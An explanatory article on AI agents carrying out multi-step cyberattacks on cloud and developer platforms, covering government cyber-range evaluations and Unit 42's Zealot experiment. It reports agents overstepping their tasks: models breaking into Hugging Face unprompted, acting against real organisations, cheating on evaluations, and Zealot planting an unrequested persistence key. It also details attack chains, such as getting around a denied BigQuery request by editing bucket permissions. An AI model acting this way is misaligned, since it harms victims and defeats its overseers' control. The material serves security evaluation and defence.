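# Autonomous multi-step cyberattacks by AI agents against cloud and software platforms

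## What an attacking AI agent is and what it seeks on cloud and developer platforms

An autonomous multi-step cyberattack is a break-in that an AI agent carries out through a long chain of actions, without a person directing each one. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, and reads the result before choosing the next. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many such attacks target cloud services and the platforms where developers write, test and publish software. Those platforms run code from strangers and often store the keys to other systems close to where that code runs.

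### The agent loop

A language model without tools "can only respond with text", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for a coding assistant. A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With tools, the coding assistant can do whatever its user could do by typing commands, which makes it useful to programmers and also explains why attackers have used coding assistants in their attacks.

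*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request. One tool updates a written plan, so the agent can revise the plan as results come in.

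In an intrusion rather than a programming task, the loop might start with the goal of reading a company's customer database. The agent plans to log in with a password from an old file and tries it, but the server rejects it. That rejection is the observation, which is added to the prompt. The agent then revises its plan with a step that nobody scripted in advance, perhaps searching for a newer file that holds the current password.

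This design works less well on long runs because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history grows too large, the harness condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost. An attacking agent could similarly lose a password it found three hundred steps earlier. Some attackers have added external memory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked actor that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of its attack tools kept a lasting record of the target's exposed systems in a separate database, and the agent switched between scanning programs based on its own reasoning.

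A fixed script can also attack without supervision, as self-spreading worms have done since the 1980s, but it cannot respond to anything its author did not foresee. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows from robotics the distinction between automation, which executes predefined tasks, and autonomy, which adapts to situations that the designers never programmed. For example, a conventional vulnerability scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches its list of known weaknesses, whereas an agent can decide which parts of the site look promising, write an attack program for them and interpret the results. Anthropic made much the same distinction in December 2024 between workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs the process itself.

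A chatbot that advises a human attacker also differs from an agent because the person has to do the harness's job by hand, typing in each suggestion, reading the error message and pasting it back. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that criminals had begun using models to perform attacks and "not just advise on how to carry them out". Google's analysts reached the same view in May 2026.

Some malware combines scripted steps with an AI model, and its autonomy is easy to overrate. QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that investigators found in 2025, checked whether an infected computer had an AI command-line tool and, if so, passed it a prewritten request to find configuration files. The model could search flexibly, but every step before and after the search followed a script.

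### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals commonly describe intrusions with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Seven stages are enough to describe the cases that follow: finding a target, gaining first access, collecting credentials, escalating privileges, moving laterally, taking data and keeping access. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is asking for access.

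All seven appear in a 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency company that Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) reconstructs. The attackers were people, probably a North Korean state group, so the theft also gives a baseline for comparison with an AI agent.

The intruders targeted a developer at the company, whom they approached about an open-source project. They first gained access when the developer downloaded an archive, moved it to a work computer and ran the code inside, which opened a hidden channel. They then entered the company's cloud from that computer, probably using the developer's logged-in sessions. There they collected credentials from the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases software when its code changes.

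One of the tokens belonged to an account with broad permissions. By using it, the intruders gained more permissions than their initial access had given them, which is called privilege escalation. With these permissions, they moved from the build pipeline to a networking component and then to the system that managed customers' accounts. Moving from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation is called lateral movement. They planted backdoors along the way to keep their access. Finally, they found a database password, used it to reset the login details of several valuable accounts, and withdrew several million dollars.

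The stages seldom run in order. In this theft, the attacker installed the first backdoor before obtaining the privileged token, and explored and collected keys again on each new system. An agent loop suits this work because nearly every stage produces text (a list of machines, a configuration file, an error message) that a model can read before choosing the next step.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, mapping each account's behaviour onto ATT&CK. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. In the longer version of the study, Anthropic says that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample includes only Anthropic users whose activity left enough detail to assess. A single campaign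 can already span most stages of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an agent that worked largely on its own from reconnaissance through lateral movement to data theft.

### Why credentials matter so much in the cloud

Traditional office networks relied largely on location for security. A computer inside the building could reach the file server, and a firewall kept out everyone else. Cloud storage, databases and management functions commonly accept requests over the internet, and whether a request succeeds depends mainly on the identity attached to it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, summarizes this as "Identity is the new perimeter" in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

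Many of these identities are service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people and have their own credentials and permissions. A backup job needs a key to the storage it copies, and a build pipeline needs permission to replace the running version of a product. Because no one is present to confirm the login on a phone, possession of the key is usually enough to gain access. Administrators also tend to grant these accounts more permissions than the job requires. One key may therefore give access to storage, databases and source code, and the source code may contain more keys. Google Cloud describes intruders who used stolen tokens to enter code repositories and found unsecured application and database tokens there.

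A valid key also appeals to an agent because logging in with it tends to work the first time and looks like ordinary traffic, whereas exploiting a software flaw may fail or crash the target. After the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* said that "non-human identities remain the pivot" and that the remedy is the same whether or not AI is involved.

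Google Cloud found that intruders exploited identity issues to gain initial access in 83% of the incidents Mandiant handled in major cloud environments and online software services in the second half of 2025. These issues included stolen credentials (21% of cases), compromised relationships with third parties (21%) and telephone impersonation (17%), so the category covers deceived help-desk clerks as well as leaked keys. The figures exclude incidents that Mandiant did not handle.

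A separate count in the same publication covers only Google Cloud, and the order there is different. Flaws in third-party software provided first entry in 44.5% of cases, and weak or absent credentials in 27.2%. The two counts cover different sets of victims, and neither measures what happens after entry, when an intruder who came in through a software flaw still needs credentials to get much further.

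These attackers were overwhelmingly human. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The 83% therefore reflects openings that people found, which are also available to agents.

How long a credential lasts matters almost as much as what it gives access to. A long-lived key works until somebody revokes it. In late 2025 an intruder entered one organisation with Amazon cloud keys that had probably leaked in 2022, in a security incident at a password-management company. A short-lived token expires by itself, often within an hour, so one leaked in 2022 would have been useless to this intruder. The program that needs the token gets a new one by proving its identity again.

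But expiry gives only limited protection, as another of Google's 2025 cases shows. It began with a supply-chain attack, which compromises trusted software or a trusted service to reach its users. An unknown group hid the QUIETVAULT malware in Nx, a popular tool on npm, a public registry from which developers install software components. At one company, an employee's code editor downloaded the compromised update, and the malware stole the employee's token for GitHub, where the company kept its code. Two days later, a second group was searching the company's GitHub environment and had exposed the credentials of a service account. On the third day, it used that account to request temporary tokens from the company's Amazon cloud, through a link the company had set up so that its build pipeline would not need a permanent cloud key.

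The request succeeded because the cloud trusted the pipeline. The role the tokens granted had excessive permissions, including permission to create new roles, and the intruders gave themselves administrator access less than 72 hours after the first theft. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed them. The tokens' short lifetime gave little protection because whoever controls a pipeline can request another token, and a single token was enough to set up lasting administrator access.

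Expiry hindered the intruders somewhat in the cryptocurrency theft, where they installed a backdoor partly to get around the time limit on a stolen service-account token. The database password they found afterwards did not expire. Time limits hinder an AI agent less than a person, because an agent that acts every few seconds can take several hundred steps in an hour, which is little time for a person exploring an unfamiliar network.

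### Platforms that run other people's code

A program can do whatever the environment it runs in permits. If a platform runs a stranger's code where that code can reach the platform's own credentials, the stranger gains initial access by using the service as intended. Developer platforms face this problem constantly because running outside code is a large part of their purpose.

Code hosts such as GitHub store source code and its history, and people leave passwords in the code by mistake. The host can also start automated jobs, known as the build pipeline, whenever somebody changes the code. The pipeline has to run a proposed change to test it, and almost anyone on the internet can propose a change to an open-source project. The same pipeline often holds the credentials used to publish the finished software or deploy it to the cloud.

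A single poisoned package in a registry can reach developers' laptops and build pipelines in many companies on the same day. Modern programs use hundreds of components written by strangers, and installing one can run its author's script before anyone has looked at the code, which is how QUIETVAULT spread.

Notebook servers let data scientists write and run code in a web browser, usually with a connection to the data they analyse. An intruder who reaches a server that doesn't require a login can run code on it without exploiting a software flaw, because the server is designed to run its users' code.

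Many cloud services run on container clusters. A container packages a program with what it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes, the most widely used cluster software, runs containers across many machines. How well containers are separated depends on their settings. In the cryptocurrency theft, one container had unusually broad rights over its host machine, which let the intruders reach beyond the container.

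Sites that process uploaded data are less safe than they look, because some data formats carry loading instructions or templates that the receiving system executes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion into its systems to a malicious dataset that ran code this way on a processing machine, from which the agents went on to gather cloud and cluster credentials.

### Four questions about autonomy

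Researchers have proposed several scales for how independent an agent is, many of them modelled on the levels of driving automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews some of these, including one in which the user only observes at the top level. Mayoral-Vilches offers six levels for security tools and does not count a system as fully autonomous if a human can veto it at any point. His main example is XBOW, a commercial system that topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submission.

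That strictness makes sense for a company deciding how closely to supervise a product, but it is less useful for describing attacks. A criminal who approves one step in a thousand would fall short of the top level, just like one who types every command. The scale also counts the ability to repair weaknesses, which an attacker doesn't need. Autonomy here means how much of an attack the agent decides itself, and four separate questions describe it better than one number.

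| Question | Fixed script | Chatbot advising a person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | A person, or a rule written in advance | The person | A person or the agent |
| Who chose the steps? | The script's author, in advance | The person, with the model's advice | Mostly the agent |
| Who dealt with failures? | Nobody, beyond what the author foresaw | The person | The agent, if it can |
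| Who decided to stop? | The author, in advance | The person | The agent, a limit in the harness, or a person who interrupts |

Responsibility for an attack depends most on who chose the target. An agent that attacks victims from its operator's list may be highly autonomous in its methods and still be a tool of the operator's plan. The case is different when an agent given some other task chooses to attack a company that nobody named.

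The detail of an agent's instructions is the useful evidence of how far it chose its own steps. An agent told only to "get into this network" chooses nearly all of them, while one whose harness prescribes a scan, then a particular exploit, then a particular search chooses very few, even if a model writes each command.

Until recently, AI agents' main weakness was recovering from failure. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of their position and could not get past simple errors without help. It also noted that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. Five months later, Hugging Face reported such an attack. An agent that diagnoses and works around a failed step gives better evidence of autonomy than one that completes a long run without errors, which a good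 script could also do.

In the loop that Bolin describes, work ends when the model stops making tool calls, so by default the model determines when the agent is finished. An operator can interrupt the agent, and a harness can limit its running time or cost. Without either, an agent that cannot reach its goal may keep trying, and each further attempt may take it beyond what its operator intended.

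A company that hosts the model can read the agent's instructions and reasoning, but a victim sees only the actions that reached its own systems. From those actions, the victim may be able to tell how the intruder handled errors, but can rarely tell who picked the target.

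## Tests on simulated networks: how many attack steps AI agents complete

Researchers usually test AI agents' ability to carry out attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders. They choose the target and can read everything the agent does. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models. A model from August 2024 completed, on average, fewer than two steps of AISI's 32-step attack. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were taking over a harder network in every run they finished.

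### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts inside the network with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, but without login details. It has to copy data out of a protected internal database. To do this, it must find machines, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from one machine to another and work out how some programs function without seeing their source code. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

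Researchers limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write in each run. The largest limit is 100 million.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the whole attack. The institute's first study of the range estimated 14 hours, so the figure is rough.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to complete it than The Last Ones. The first models to get near the end of The Last Ones failed on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, before they reached the industrial equipment.

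### Scores from March to July 2026

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8.

Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by as much as 59%. The gains were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6. An attacker needs no particular skill to do this and little money, since AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. But the model averaged only 16 of the 32 steps at that budget, and if the same trend had continued, it would have needed several hundred times as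 many tokens to average all 32.

The best single run in the study reached step 22 of 32. Folkerts and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to finish, so the last ten steps contain more than half of the work. Step counts therefore overstate how close a partial run came to success. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never got past three.

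The first complete run came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed around the start of May with 2 complete runs in 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. Neither model completed Cooling Tower. In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher scores for both models, including the first complete runs of Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview's new results came from a newer version of the model.

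| Reported | Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 | None | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| About 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Mid-May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mid-May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

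Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of its ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The rise from 3 to 6 could therefore be partly luck, and the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores is almost meaningless. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

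By July, newer models had overtaken both. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each of the 32 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the run, the chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%.

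If an agent that is 95% reliable at each step can retry each failed step once, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and its chance of finishing rises from 19% to about 92%. In this simple model, noticing a failure and trying again helps the agent more than raising its reliability to 99%.

The same formula can be used to calculate per-step reliability from the share of runs completed. Finishing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 6 in 10 to about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the number of complete runs, which may partly explain why scores on The Last Ones stayed at zero for so long and then rose within weeks.

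But real steps are not independent, and AISI's averages suggest this. If every step were equally hard, Mythos Preview, which finished 3 runs in 10, would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it averaged 22. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would have finished about one run in five, but it never finished. Both gaps are what one would expect if most steps are fairly easy for a given model and a few are very hard. For instance, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

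Retries help much less at a step like that. A second attempt will probably work if the first failed because a server was busy, but an agent that doesn't understand the server's protocol will probably fail again for the same reason.

Steps also depend on what the agent learned earlier. An agent that overlooks a password at step 5 may be unable to take step 12, even if it has the skill for it. An earlier discovery can also let the agent skip some planned steps, since one administrator's password may open several machines. AISI cautions that a stall alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

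### AgentCyberRange: failed chains and noisy attacks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where multi-step attacks fail. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built a set of test networks that other researchers can download and run. They describe it as the first open set with several cyber ranges.

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, the agent receives the address of a web application and has to find and exploit its weaknesses from outside. The 15 real applications have 110 weaknesses, 18 of which were not public. In the second, the agent starts at an entry point to a network like a company's, and the test is how far it can spread. The eight test networks contain 156 machines, but only 43 belong to an attack path, and the rest are there to waste the attacker's time. An automatic checker looks for evidence of success on each machine, so an agent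 gets no credit for just claiming it.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks on average over three attempts. The other five solved between 5.7% and 15.0% of the network tasks. These scores can't be compared with those on The Last Ones, because the agents had at most two hours and 500 steps for each network and had to distinguish real targets from decoys.

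Results varied a great deal between attempts. GPT-5.5's score rises from 31.7% to 43.9% if a network task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded. The higher figure would matter more to a criminal who can make three attempts. On one machine, GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt using a ready-made attack tool, but got in on another by writing its own attack program.

The researchers also gave the agents hints to find out what limited them. Telling them which web pages were vulnerable raised success by up to 21.8 percentage points, so finding the weak page was a large part of the difficulty. Inside the networks, a map of the machines helped several agents very little. They also needed to be told the specific weaknesses, and even with both hints GPT-5.5 reached only 46.3%.

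One failed chain shows why a map was not enough. The intended route led through a company wiki, whose pages contained a login for the server that stored the company's source code. The agent could then have read that code and found a flaw in a third application. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for credentials, so they never reached the code. PentestGPT-V2, an agent specialised in security testing, failed on the same task. Human intruders routinely search a newly captured system for credentials, as in the cryptocurrency theft that Google Cloud reconstructed.

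Some of these ranges are also defended by antivirus software, honeypots (decoy services that legitimate users have no reason to touch), and in some cases a second AI agent that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. When the antivirus software deleted a program that an agent had planted, the agent could alter the program and quickly regain access. However, agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, so a person watching the alerts would have had plenty of chances to notice them.

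### Do the scores hold up on defended networks?

The main objection to AISI's early results is that the simulated network, The Last Ones, has no security staff, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged this in April and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Retrying has almost no downside for an agent on an undefended range, but on a monitored network each extra action can expose it. For example, if each action has a 2% chance of triggering an alert that gets the intruder thrown out, an agent that needs 32 actions finishes undetected about 52% of the time. If failed attempts double that to 64 actions, the figure falls to 27%.

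AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses part of the objection. AISI spent five months building it to simulate a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route to success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for signs of attack). The agents' goal was to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password, and they received no further guidance.

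On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed in every run.

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

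The models' methods are perhaps more striking than their score. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of original research on its earlier ranges. This behavior also contrasts with the poor recovery from errors that the *International AI Safety Report* described in February.

The test was easier than AISI had intended, though, because a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no login details. Agents often find shortcuts in tests, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how an agent got a high score.

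AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. In July, agents in another AISI test had acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* discloses.

The range had automated endpoint protection, but no security team or AI system to respond to alerts. AISI also turned off one Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The result is strong evidence that careful configuration and automatic protection may not be enough against these models. It doesn't show whether the models could evade people monitoring the network. A security team that noticed the intrusion would have time to react during a median run of 15 hours, but the five-hour run could finish overnight.

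Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly said that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But many companies don't have one, and Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

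AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an attacker using the public versions would face refusals and monitoring that the tests left out. But a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could raise the scores. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

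In separate tests, the security company Irregular found a similar jump between the same two generations of models. Irregular has models attack off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In September 2026, the success rate on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra also did better on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which test whether a model can recover from failures.

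### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, and the model itself may take more or less time. The researchers run a model on many self-contained hacking tasks and use its success rates to estimate how long a task can be before success falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

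In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is almost 6-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. In May, AISI did not know whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

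The exact figures are uncertain, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where the model becomes unreliable. AISI also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the most it allows on its ranges. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

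The direction of the trend is much more certain. The estimated doubling time is 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that uses software engineering tasks instead, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

A model with a long time horizon can still fail on a long attack chain. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, but in the same month it finished the range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Each task is self-contained, whereas on a range the agent has to carry what it learns from one machine to the next.

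### How far behind are open-weight models?

The models that score highest in these tests run on their developers' own computers, where the developers can monitor and ban users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without that supervision. The developer cannot withdraw the model once it is public, and users can often train it to stop refusing requests. Defenders therefore have roughly until open-weight models catch up to prepare.

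In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on individual hacking tasks. On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this second comparison less weight because it has few simulated networks, but the result fits the other evidence that long attack chains are harder than single tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

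Refusals barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes declined a task, and the testers asked again. A full run on The Last Ones cost only an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models on these tasks.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months. That forecast assumes the lag stays the same through a period of unusually large jumps. AISI had warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag could well grow for a while if the leading developers keep accelerating.

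### What the scores can show about cloud platforms

None of these ranges closely resembles a cloud platform. Zero Energy runs entirely on the simulated company's own machines, with no cloud identity service, a setup that AISI calls unusual today. AgentCyberRange includes build pipelines and AI applications, but Liu and colleagues did not test supply-chain attacks or the abuse of cloud permissions.

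Some of the skills should carry over to cloud platforms. Agents had to search captured machines for credentials and try them elsewhere to get far on both AISI's and Liu's ranges, and an agent that can do this can do the same with cloud keys. Much of the work on Zero Energy, however, concerned the inner workings of Windows networks. An intruder with a valid cloud key may need none of that, but has to work out what the key permits and which other identities it can reach.

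Cloud attacks may also need fewer steps. In the QUIETVAULT case, the intruders got from a stolen token to administrator access in only a few steps. At 95% reliability per step, a chain of seven independent steps succeeds about 70% of the time, compared with 19% for a chain of 32. An agent that rarely finishes The Last Ones could therefore still be dangerous to a company with one key that has too many permissions. But cloud providers can log requests centrally and limit how long credentials last, and the ranges don't test either defense.

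For two weeks in the summer of 2026, AISI staff used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of the institute's cloud research platform, and AISI found and fixed several real problems. Models can evidently recognise mistakes in a real cloud setup. But the staff were directing the search on a system they knew, while an attacking agent would have to find such a mistake for itself and then exploit it. Zealot, an experimental attack on a Google Cloud environment, tested whether agents could do this.

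## Zealot: an experimental attack on a Google Cloud environment

In April 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an experiment in which Zealot, a system of AI agents, stole data from a test environment in Google Cloud. Its only instruction was to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing very large tables. Nobody told it which machine to attack or which permissions to look for. Google Cloud refused its direct request for the data, but Zealot got it by combining other permissions.

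### A supervisor and three specialists

Zealot consists of a supervisor agent and three specialist agents. The supervisor receives the goal and decides which specialist acts next. The infrastructure agent maps networks. The application security agent looks for flaws in web applications and collects credentials, which the cloud security agent uses to explore permissions, storage and data. After each turn, the specialist reports back and the supervisor chooses again.

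The supervisor keeps a shared record of the machines, credentials and cloud resources found so far, the goals achieved and the data taken. A specialist can add findings to this record but sees only the instruction the supervisor wrote for it. The record keeps a stolen password from getting lost in a long message history. Unit 42 also tried agents without a central supervisor, but they repeated each other's work or interfered with each other.

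The specialists are divided by field rather than by stage of attack, which helped in one test. The first service account that Zealot captured had few permissions, but the cloud security agent noticed a link to a second private network. The supervisor sent the infrastructure agent back to scan that network, and it found a vulnerable application that a single scan at the start would have missed. Breaking into the application gave Zealot a second service account with much broader permissions.

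### From a web application to the database

Zealot started on a virtual machine (a rented computer) inside the test environment, so it did not have to break in from the internet. In the run that Unit 42 describes step by step, the infrastructure agent found a link to another private network, through which it could reach a machine running a web application.

The application had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests the outsider chooses. The application security agent used this flaw to query the machine's metadata service. Cloud providers run such services so that programs can fetch short-lived tokens instead of storing passwords. The request came from the machine itself, so the service returned the token of the machine's service account.

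From this point on, the agents needed only the service account's permissions, not further software flaws. The account could look up permissions and list the datasets in BigQuery. The cloud security agent picked a dataset whose label, "production", suggested that it held sensitive data. The agent tried to open the dataset but got an "Access Denied" error.

The agent then tried an indirect route through cloud storage. The account had permission to create a bucket (a container for files) and evidently to export the BigQuery table into it. The export worked, but the account could not read files in the new bucket. However, it could change the bucket's access rules, so the agent gave the account an administrator role over the bucket's files, which allowed it to read the exported table.

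The permission to change access rules was decisive because an account that has it can give itself any right those rules control. Such a combination of permissions could easily arise by accident. A nightly reporting job might need to create buckets, export tables and share the files with colleagues. An administrator who checked these permissions one at a time might not notice that together they give access to the whole table. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) says such escalation paths "emerge only at the system level".

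### Adapting to the refusal

Repeating the request would have failed because the account lacked permission, so the agent had to find another route to the same data. It was then denied a second time, at the bucket, and solved that problem in a different way.

The detour used a standard BigQuery feature, exporting tables to storage, and Unit 42 acknowledges that the attacks were not new. The agent's achievement was recognising that this feature would get it past the refusal.

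The episode also casts doubt on some of Unit 42's advice. The team argues that Zealot depends on a chain of misconfigurations, and that breaking the chain at any point stalls the operation. But the denied request was such a break, and the agent worked around it. Removing a permission stops an agent only if no other combination of permissions leads to the same data.

### How autonomous was Zealot?

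People chose the target, since the instruction named BigQuery and the researchers had built the environment. The agent chose only the particular dataset.

The agents chose most of the steps, but the researchers had already divided the work into three fields and given each specialist agent suitable tools. Zealot therefore had more help than a single agent with a general-purpose harness would have.

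Agents recovered from some failures themselves and needed human help with others. The cloud security agent got past both refusals by itself. The infrastructure agent often exhaustively examined a single network address that a person could immediately see was irrelevant. In several other cases, agents got stuck in loops until a person stepped in. Unit 42 had wanted a fully autonomous system but concluded that human help remained important. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* repeats the more optimistic reading in its title, but Unit 42 does not report how often people intervened, so it is hard to judge how minimal the oversight was.

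The instruction also defined the mission as complete once the data was out. Even so, an agent planted a login key on a machine it had compromised so that it could return later, which nobody had asked it to do. Unit 42 sees this as a sign of "emergent intelligence". A simpler explanation is that keeping access is a standard stage of an intrusion, and a model trained on many descriptions of intrusions may add it by default. Either way, the operator's practical problem is that an agent told to copy some data may also do things the task does not require.

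### How far the result applies to real companies

Unit 42 planted the weaknesses, so a route to the data was certain to exist. A real company's cloud may have no such route, or may have one that is hard to find among thousands of irrelevant machines. That difficulty matters because Zealot's infrastructure agent wasted a lot of time on irrelevant addresses even in a test environment.

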